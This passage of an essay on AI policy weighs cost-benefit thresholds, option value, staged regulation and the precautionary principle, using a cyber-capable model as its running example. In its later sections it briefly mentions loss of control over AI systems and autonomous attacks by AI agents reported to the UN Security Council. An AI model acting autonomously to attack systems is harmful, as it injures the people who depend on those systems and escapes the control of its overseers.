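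Douglas has a more convincing reply, because she points to decisions that officials never see. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of the rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed about some growths and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review. The more borderline growths a pathologist calls cancerous, the more dangerous dioxin looks, so these judgements can encourage rules that are too strict or too lax.

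The higher doses of dioxin damaged the liver in ways a pathologist could recognise, so hiding which rats had received it would not have solved the problem. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

People who test AI models have to make similar judgements. The misconfigured router in the Zero Energy test, for example, makes it debatable how much the models' successes should count. If the testers lean towards caution, and the regulator then applies a low threshold because missing a harm would be so serious, they count the same concern twice. Testers can reduce this risk by reporting borderline results separately, so that the regulator can see how much the estimate depends on them.

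### When nobody can estimate the probability

The formula is of little use to a regulator who cannot estimate p. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to possible events, from uncertainty, where they can list the events but cannot assign probabilities to them. In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering government approval for new AI models, and Lyons (2026) used a version of this distinction to oppose the idea in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. He argued that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable because its chemical properties are fixed, while a language model's dangers are "unknown unknowns" because its behaviour emerges from billions of numerical settings and an almost endless range of uses.

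Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that risk management cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that governments should give more attention to insurance and to compensating people who are harmed. Lyons, who drew on her work, would himself rely on self-policing by developers, backed by lawsuits.

This argument treats two problems as one. Knight was concerned with events that people can name, whereas an unknown unknown is a harm that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two problems in *Dark Speculation* and think frontier AI presents both. But everyone can name the harm of someone using a flaw-finding model to attack a hospital, and Lyons himself calls the risks of models like Mythos "very clear".

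For a harm of this kind, the regulator needs to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 5%, an expert who estimates 10% and one who estimates 40% support the same decision. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly suggests that policymakers may need to tighten safety standards based on interim test results, before precise probabilities are known. If the experts' estimates range from 1% to 30%, they do not settle whether to regulate. The regulator can then look for better evidence, or for a cheaper or better-targeted rule, which would have a lower threshold.

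A regulator that leaves the model alone because p is unknowable acts as it would if it believed p was below 5%. The benefits of AI are also extremely uncertain, as *Radical Optionality* points out, so it would be inconsistent to treat the benefits lost to a rule as known and the danger as guesswork. Even Howell's preferred remedy needs some estimate of p, because an insurer has to set a premium.

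Some people would do without probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a method called maximin. Carpenter and colleagues instead propose a way to estimate the probabilities. One group would write detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Carpenter and colleagues base the idea on the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to consider a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. They expect the exercise to restrain both alarm and complacency, because underwriters who see every step of a scenario can notice the implausible ones.

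The Atlanta exercise is a better precedent for estimating the size of a loss (L) than its probability (p). The government asked insurers how much the bomb would cost them, which they could work out from the buildings and workers they covered downwind. It did not ask how likely the bomb was, which insurers could not have estimated nearly as well from their records.

Lyons and Howell have a stronger case on harms that nobody has imagined. A regulator cannot estimate what share of such a harm a rule would prevent, so the formula does not support an expensive rule whose only purpose is to guard against surprises.

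### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The threshold falls as L grows. If the loss were $100 trillion instead of $200 billion, the $3 billion rule that prevents 30% of it would be worth adopting at a probability of one in 10,000. For human extinction, the threshold might be too low for anyone to distinguish from zero. Anyone who could describe a terrible enough outcome could then seemingly justify almost any rule.

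The economist Martin Weitzman stated this problem mathematically in what he called the dismal theorem. His 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, is about global warming, but he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes. The theorem concerns probability distributions with fat tails, in which the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome becomes more extreme.

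Whether extreme losses dominate the expected loss depends on how fast their probability falls as they grow larger. Suppose a loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely. Each tenfold step then adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If a loss ten times larger is only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

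Weitzman argued that ignorance itself tends to make tails fat, because past observations provide much less information about extreme outcomes than about common ones. Even if the true distribution is an ordinary bell curve, someone who has to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations should make predictions with Student's t-distribution, which has fat tails. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and found that the expected value of protection against disaster becomes infinite. Taken literally, the result implies that society should give up everything it produces to avoid the danger.

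William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, first in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and then more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). In his simplified version, the probability density of a very low level of consumption c is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. An extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−α), where α measures risk aversion. The expected value of an extra unit is the integral of the product, c^(k−α), and this integral is finite near zero only if α is less than k + 1. Nordhaus examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Taking k to be 3, he concluded that the infinite result would need an α of at least 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

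He also showed that the assumption about consumption has an implausible consequence. If $10 trillion would deflect a killer asteroid, society would have to pay it however small the chance of a collision, even one in a number with a million zeros.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount. But he argued that removing the infinity still leaves a large number, which depends heavily on how the economist cuts off the tail of the distribution. He compared the choice to buying fire insurance. If one expert says a house needs it and an equally credible expert says it does not, the owner should not toss a coin, because going without needed insurance is much worse than buying unneeded insurance. He also thought it wrong to treat a probability as zero merely because it is small and imprecise.

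Nordhaus seems right about the infinity, and Weitzman about how fragile the finite answer can be. A regulator can check for this fragility. In Nordhaus's example, planners deciding how far from a fault people may build first ignore any earthquake that comes less than once in a hundred years. They can then include rarer and rarer earthquakes and see whether the safe distance keeps growing. A regulator of AI could likewise count only attacks that cost up to $200 billion, then include those that cost up to $2 trillion, then $20 trillion. If the decision changes, it depends on a guess about the tail, and the regulator should admit this. Otherwise, the dispute about extremes does not affect the decision. The regulator should also check whether the answer is built into a model's assumptions. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), for example, losses jump once an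 AI system passes a critical point, and their heavy tail depends partly on the assumption that they can grow without bound.

Nordhaus also points out that if no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they are irrelevant to the choice of policy, however bad they are. In the formula, e is zero for them. When p is tiny, it may be unclear whether a rule helps or hurts. Withholding the flaw-finding model might prevent a one-in-a-million catastrophe, or it might cause one by leaving a flaw in the power grid unrepaired. A vast loss should count in favour of a rule only if there is a specific reason to think the rule makes the loss less likely overall.

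The case for guarding against catastrophe can be made without relying on tiny probabilities. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. His main case assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that at most half of this risk can be removed, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. But the best amount can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. The result depends heavily on how effective the spending is, and Jones had to assume a wide range of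 values for this.

According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants regulators who face a possible catastrophe to achieve their ends by the least costly means, but does not insist on a full cost-benefit analysis. This standard would help a regulator choose between two rules that give the same protection, but not decide how much protection to provide.

### The hidden cost of lost innovation

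Critics of early regulation often argue that it does much more damage than it appears to. An agency can add up what companies spend on compliance, but it cannot count the products that nobody developed because of the rule. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the scholar McGinnis, who warns that regulating AI for existential risk would obstruct progress that brings "extraordinary benefits". Lyons adds that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to get a licence much more easily than a start-up can, so licensing would leave fewer competitors and less innovation.

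Rules can also prevent people from learning how to live with a technology. An article from AEI, the American think tank that published Lyons's and Howell's work, gives the example of laws that required a man with a flag to accompany early motor vehicles. According to the article, people got used to slow vehicles and did not get out of the way quickly enough when the laws ended, so many more were hurt. This is plausible, but the laws' overall effect is hard to establish without knowing how many people vehicles would have hurt during those years if the laws had not existed.

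These costs belong in C. The $12 billion rule in the table could be the $3 billion rule with $9 billion of lost innovation added, which raises the threshold from 5% to 20%. The losses may also include lives. If the $3 billion rule instead delayed by a year a drug that would have saved 1,000 people, valuing each life at $10 million would bring the rule's cost to $13 billion and the threshold to about 22%. Jones notes that in earlier work he found that relatively large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality.

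Estimates of the benefits lost to regulation can also be too high. A rule that delays a model by six months deprives people of six months of its benefits, not all of them, and they lose even less if they can use a similar model in the meantime. The loss also depends on the kind of rule. A ban or a licensing scheme can keep a useful product off the market, whereas a duty to register a model rarely will. A company that expects a rule to block or delay an important product can name the product and say how long the delay would be. An agency has some chance of checking a claim like that, but very little chance of checking a general claim about lost progress.

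## When waiting to learn is worth more than acting now

A regulator can often decide part of a question now and leave the rest until it knows more. The threshold formula leaves out this possibility. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and two papers from 1974 showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits it.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher modeled a planner who can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the undeveloped land will turn out to be. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace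 uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. A planner who waits can save the forest if it proves valuable and build the road if it does not. Using averages ignores this ability to respond to new information, which building today gives up.

### A two-period example

Imagine that a company wants to release an AI model. If the model is harmless, full release brings society $10 billion in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case full release causes an irreversible net loss of $100 billion, whichever period it starts in. Ignoring interest, the choices compare as follows, in billions of dollars:

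| Choice | Result if harmless (80%) | Result if harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release fully now | 20 | −100 | −4 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold back for one period, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Release at one-tenth scale, learn the truth, then decide | 11 | −10 | 6.8 |
| Release fully, with a sure way to stop the harm after a loss of 10 | 20 | −10 | 14 |

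A regulator who considers only the first two rows will ban the model, since zero is better than −4. Waiting one period is better than either option, because the regulator can then release the model if it is harmless and ban it if it is not. The fourth row applies if people can learn the truth only by using the model. In that case, a small release limits both the gain and the risk, and is nearly as good as learning the truth without releasing the model.

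Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If B is the uncertain benefit of going ahead in the second period, and not going ahead is worth zero, then

option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where E means the expected value. The first term describes someone who learns B before choosing, and the second someone who has to choose on the average. In the example the first term is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The average benefit of a second-period release is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the second term is zero and the option value is 8. It can never be negative, because a person who receives information is free to ignore it.

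Option value can also reverse a decision to go ahead. If the chance of harm were 10%, immediate release would be worth 8, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But waiting one period would be worth 9. With these payoffs, counting option value changes the decision whenever the chance of harm is between about 9% and 17%. The example illustrates Henry's point about averages.

The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. In the example, a regulator who held the model back and learned nothing would face the same bad odds a period later.

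Economists have seldom measured how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified somewhat more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued a year's chance to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. These results differ too much to give an AI regulator a rule of thumb, so it has to work out what it expects to learn and how that would change its decision.

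### Delaying the technology or delaying the rule

"Wait for the evidence" can mean delaying the technology while people study it, as in the third row of the table, or delaying the rule while the technology goes ahead, as in the first and last rows. A company that asks the government to wait usually means delaying the rule. Doing so is worth −4 if the harm is irreversible and 14 if the government is sure to stop the technology early.

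Most cases lie in between. If s is the probability that the government stops the harm after a loss of 10 rather than 100, releasing the model and delaying the rule is worth −4 + 18s. Holding the model back is worth 8, so releasing it is better only if s is greater than two-thirds. The argument for delaying a rule is therefore strong where officials would notice the harm quickly and have the power and skill to stop it. Otherwise, the same argument supports delaying the technology.

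A temporary restriction may also stay in place after the reasons for it are gone. *Radical Optionality* warns that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. If there were an even chance that the government would never lift the restriction in the third row, holding back would be worth 4 instead of 8. Delaying the rule would then be better if s were above about 44%.

Delay may also cause permanent losses, as when patients die waiting for a drug. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where waiting allows irreversible warming and acting spends money that nobody can recover. Irreversibility alone therefore does not favour caution, and a regulator has to compare what each choice would make permanent.

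Reversibility is also a matter of degree, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out, and delay can mean missing a brief opportunity. If criminals use the flaw-finding model to attack a hospital, the hospital can restore its computers but cannot make stolen patient records private again. But withholding the model may deprive defenders of their head start on repairs.

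A regulator can sometimes allow most of a technology's benefits and still keep most of the ability to restrict it later. If customers use an AI model through its developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards later or switch the model off. It can't do either once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A regulator who is unsure about the danger therefore has a much better reason to delay publication than to delay access through the developer's servers.

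### Learning from time and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the two-period idea to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and they do damage in proportion to how productive it has become.

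A sector should adopt the new technology when

immediate gain > μ × λ × η × K

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back. K is the discounted loss from being stuck, including the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. Each year without a disaster lowers μ slightly, so more sectors adopt over time, starting with the least dangerous. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

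In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors that have adopted the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

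A technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, but only when the damage it could do is large. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging. It also places more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

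The delays are long because people in the example learn slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. If a disaster took two years to arrive on average instead of 20, the same equations would allow full adoption of the faster-growing technology after about 13 years. The example supports gradual adoption, but it gives little reason to think that adopting AI in particular should take half a century.

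In this model, companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be very bad for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to use it. Taxing use at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption without changing this order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than leaving companies alone by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting the others use it freely. The government would need some knowledge of which sectors are dangerous, but would not have to set a separate tax for each.

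The model assumes that people learn at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. The economist Joshua Gans challenged this assumption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which a harm comes to light only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. The possibility of learning then affects first-period adoption in these ways:

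| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| By studying AI without using it | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Learning by using AI can make adoption worthwhile even for a pessimistic planner, one who would not adopt it without a chance to learn. Let b be the benefit of full adoption per period, d the damage per period if AI is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below b/d. When people learn by using AI and can reverse adoption, the limit rises to (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). With a benefit of 10, damage of 20 and equal weight on both periods, the limit rises from one-half to two-thirds. If the probability of harm is 60%, society should adopt AI despite an expected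 loss in the first period, because it can stop if AI proves harmful and keep benefiting if it does not.

Gans thinks laboratory study works well for things that behave the same way outside the lab, such as drugs and building materials, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A trial might show that chatbots make school assessment harder but miss the new ways of teaching that develop later. Without releasing the flaw-finding model, testers can measure its skill at attacks but not how criminals and hospitals would respond to it.

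His argument is a good reason to want pilots, but regulators may learn less from a pilot than the table suggests. The figure of 6.8 assumes that a one-tenth release is certain to reveal any harm. If the pilot could miss a harm, and the regulator allows full release when it finds none, the pilot has to detect a real harm at least 62% of the time to be worth running. Under Gans's assumption, a one-tenth release would detect it only 10% of the time. No size of pilot would then be worthwhile in this example, since even the best size, 70% of full scale, would lose 2.2 on average.

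The choice of users matters as well as their number. The experience of Anthropic's partners with Mythos Preview could show how useful the model is to defenders and how often it produces false reports. But a year without misuse by these partners would be almost no evidence of what criminals would do with it.

People can also learn about a technology's safety through dedicated research, not just through time and use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a scenario that starts with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that probability to 51%, while every new capability still arrives on its original date. These percentages depend on assumed judgements about risk, so they are not forecasts. But a pause is worth only what people learn during it, and the model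 illustrates how they might learn the same things without one.

### Radical optionality

In April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI proposed "radical optionality" for AI, a strategy in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. The technology would go ahead in the meantime, so this strategy delays the rule. In terms of the example, they want to raise s, the chance that a government can stop a harm in time.

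*Radical Optionality* makes four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that AI systems will arrive within ten years and transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. Second, nobody knows what these systems will be able to do or how best to control their risks. Third, a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Fourth, the institutions to oversee it will take years to build, so a government cannot wait until the systems arrive to start building them.

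Winter and Bullock object to detailed early rules mainly because they think governments predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, the United States passed a law on home taping of music, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Winter and Bullock would have governments collect information instead. Developers would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details privately to an agency, and outside auditors would check whether developers followed their policies. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves, share results with allies, help developers protect their models from theft, and hire many more technical experts.

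Most of this would cost developers little. One reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the US government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The expense would fall mainly on taxpayers, and the strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on it. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify a measure's cost many times over. That is plausible for an agency's budget, given the size of the possible losses, but it does not help a government choose between measures, since almost any of them would pass this test. Governments would still have to choose, because skilled staff are scarce even when there is plenty of money.

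Critics may worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agency, and that powers to collect information are hard to abuse. They leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could abuse them, and they cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. They think the government misused powers meant for emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish the company over a contract.

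This makes the strategy safer, but an agency that can only collect information may see a danger coming and have no authority to stop it. It would then have to ask for a new law, and *Radical Optionality* notes that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Like Bommasani's group, Winter and Bullock suggest settling the response in advance, through if-then rules that take effect only if a stated condition is met. The agency could then act without waiting for a new law, because the legislature would have passed the rule before the danger arrived. Winter and Bullock do not draft such a rule.

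They also consider whether private bodies could regulate instead. The leading proposals for private regulation still need a competent government office to license the regulators, and an industry group cannot force an unwilling company to follow its standards. They accept that letting an agency update rules quickly can reduce the public's say, but they think an unprepared government would be worse for democratic legitimacy, because it might respond to a crisis by taking over AI development in secret.

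In a shorter account of the strategy, Bullock (2026) concedes that it does not go far enough for someone confident that strict rules would do more good than harm, but argues that such a person should still prefer it to doing nothing. He is right about the measures, since information and expertise would also help to enforce strict rules. But the measures could be excellent even if the advice to avoid heavy regulation for now is wrong. That advice depends on the harm still being stoppable once the evidence is clear.

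### Amodei's case for binding rules in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that the time for the next stage had come. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was already clear in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but much less clear what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law at that time, he argues, would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important risks.

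He draws on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, he writes, unimportant ones were likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks were not on the list. A company can correct such a policy fairly easily, but laws are harder to correct. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, including SB 53 in California and RAISE in New York. This information was meant to help legislators write better-targeted rules later.

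By June 2026 Amodei thought that Mythos Preview had shown the danger to be real. He called for binding rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He also thought a third stage might follow, in which the most powerful systems would resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and would need stricter control. But he did not want governments to adopt that stricter control yet, for the same reason he had not wanted binding rules in 2024.

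The argument uses option value soundly, because the case for an expensive rule improves as disclosure helps people learn how to aim it. It is strongest for cyberattacks, where Mythos Preview gave legislators a specific capability to test for. It is weaker for the other dangers Amodei wants the tests to cover, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. By his account of 2024, that sounds like a reason for more disclosure before binding rules.

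A good reply to this objection is that a compulsory test produces information as well as restricting developers, so it can be worthwhile before a danger is certain. Only three months after the essay, Bengio told the UN Security Council about autonomous attacks by AI agents. A government that had waited for such evidence before setting up tests would have started late.

### Deciding when to move to the next stage

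Both strategies depend on a government recognising when to tighten its rules, but neither gives a measurable condition for doing so. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments act when it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed. Amodei says the risks of 2026 are clearly here, but he does not say what result would have shown that they were not, or what would justify his third stage. People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about when it has become clear, so such a condition does not settle their argument.

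A precise condition can fail too. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built one of the most advanced models of the time from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency update such definitions. A condition based on what a model can do would probably stay useful longer than one based on its cost, although testers would still have to agree on how to measure capability.

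How early the condition should apply depends on how long the response will take. *Radical Optionality* says that recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and designing legal powers takes years, but gives no figures. One rough guide is Britain's AI Security Institute, which had done at least two years of research when it tested Mythos Preview. Britain has given it roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and, as a research body, it has no power to block a release. A regulator with less money and more duties might well take longer.

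Capabilities can change enormously in that time. By the institute's figure, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a government that needed two years to respond would have to start when models could complete tasks only about one thirty-fourth as long as those it feared. Hardly any legislature would adopt strict rules on such remote evidence. If an agency with trained staff and legal powers already existed and could act within three months, the government could wait until models could complete tasks nearly two-thirds as long.

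The best argument for building institutions early is that a government able to act quickly can wait for better evidence. It holds even if strict rules are never needed. In the two-period example, releasing the model with a sure way to stop the harm is worth $6 billion more than holding it back, so society should be willing to pay up to that much for the ability to stop it. Amodei's own proposal also requires building the ability to act in advance. An agency modelled on the aviation regulator would need staff and tests before it could judge its first model, and he worried in June that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

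Somebody also has to decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic found and announced the evidence that Amodei relies on, and his essay is in effect one developer's judgement that the next stage has begun. A less open company could have discovered the same capability and kept quiet. Winter and Bullock would leave the decision to public authorities supervised by elected politicians, but those authorities may lack expertise or independence. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the risk that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. A reader of Bullock's article raised the problem of independence. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the members of the Federal Trade Commission, and the reader thought this would make it very hard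 to build an expert staff there.

Neither strategy sets a condition for loosening the rules. *Radical Optionality* says only that its measures would become mostly redundant if progress in AI stalled, and Amodei discusses only how control might tighten. Yet the argument for holding a technology back to learn about it depends on the government lifting the restrictions if the findings are reassuring. A rule that expires after a fixed period unless the legislature renews it would help ensure this, although a legislature as slow as Congress might let a necessary rule lapse.

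## The precautionary principle and its record of false alarms

Few governments work out a threshold or an option value for each new technology. Many adopt a general presumption instead, and the best known is the precautionary principle. Roughly, it permits or requires a government to act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that the danger exists. Versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents, according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), and they differ so much that a person can sensibly accept some and reject others.

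### What the versions require

The most widely cited version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on at a 1992 summit. In 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where they agreed on a more demanding version. Their statement appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is longer and closer to a manual for officials.

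Each version has three parts: a threat, a level of knowledge about it, and a response.

| Version | Threat | Knowledge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to human health or the environment | Science has not fully established some causes and effects | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
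| European Commission | Effects that may breach the level of protection a society has chosen | A scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk | Decide whether to act, and keep any measure proportionate, consistent and open to review |

The Rio version only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much or because the damage would be slight. The Wingspread version makes precaution a duty and doesn't require the damage to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective.

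The European Commission's version of the precautionary principle leaves more to judgement. Officials may respond by funding research, informing the public, banning a product or doing nothing, and they must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. They may put the burden of proof on the producer in particular cases, but the Commission rejects this as a general rule. It also rejects the goal of zero risk. A measure should last as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept, so it could last indefinitely if nobody does the research.

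The response that the principle requires makes the most practical difference. Sunstein reports that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished four versions, which would treat the flaw-finding model very differently. The mildest merely allows the regulator to act without proof that attacks will follow. Another requires a margin of safety, so the company would have to keep the model's hacking skill well below the level that testers consider dangerous. A stricter version requires the best available safeguards unless the company can show that the model poses no appreciable risk. The strictest bans the model unless the company can show this.

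### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein attacks only the strong versions of the precautionary principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the rule expensive. But rules create risks too. Selling an AI model that finds software flaws could help attackers, withholding it could hinder defenders, and selling it only to vetted customers carries some of both risks. The strong versions therefore forbid all three options.

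Sunstein argues that the strong principle seems to guide people only because they apply it to some risks and not others. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, assume that nature is benign, and fear the dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and the side effects of rules. Governments are selective too. When Sunstein wrote, Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

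He doesn't object to weak versions such as the Rio Declaration's, which he finds useful against people who demand certainty. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. But a government that doesn't demand certainty still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the Rio version doesn't help with that.

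Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule that companies must prove their products safe, which gives them a reason to research the risks. If the rule applies only to companies that want to sell something, it no longer paralyzes regulators by forbidding every choice they could make. But it still neglects the risks of going without a product. A company that could not prove its model safe would have to keep it off the market, even if hospitals would have been safer with it.

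### Whether the principle is coherent

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, the philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) proved that certain precautionary rules contradict other requirements of rational choice. One of these rules applies when two actions could lead to equally bad "fatal" outcomes, meaning outcomes bad enough to call for precaution, and neither outcome is negligibly unlikely. If one action is sufficiently more likely to lead to such an outcome, the rule favours the other action. Peterson thought that every defender of precaution should accept at least this rule.

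Peterson combined the rule with three requirements. People must be able to rank their options consistently. They must not prefer an action to one whose results are at least as good whatever happens. The third requirement, which he called the Archimedean condition, is that if the ordinary benefits of an action get somewhat worse, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for it.

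A simplified example shows how the precautionary rule can conflict with weighing risks against benefits. Plan A for releasing a model has a 60% chance of a large benefit, a 30% chance of a small benefit and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Plan B has a 45% chance of a large benefit, a 50% chance of a small benefit and a 5% chance of catastrophe. If B's lower chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for its smaller expected benefit, the two plans are equally good. But the precautionary rule favours B because B is half as likely to end in catastrophe, which contradicts the judgment that the plans are equally good.

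Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects the Archimedean condition because the point of precaution is that ordinary benefits cannot make up for some outcomes. He also objects that Peterson's rule compares actions only by their most likely fatal outcome. It could therefore favour an action with five separate fatal outcomes, each 6% likely, over an action with one that is 10% likely. The theorem also assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, although some of the strongest cases for precaution involve surprises, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer.

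Rush Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) showed that contradictions remain even when people cannot compare every likelihood or every value. One of its two main results uses a rule under which two actions that are equally likely to be catastrophic must both be acceptable. Most people would choose the one with the greater benefits, and Stewart accepts that a defender of precaution might reject this part of the rule.

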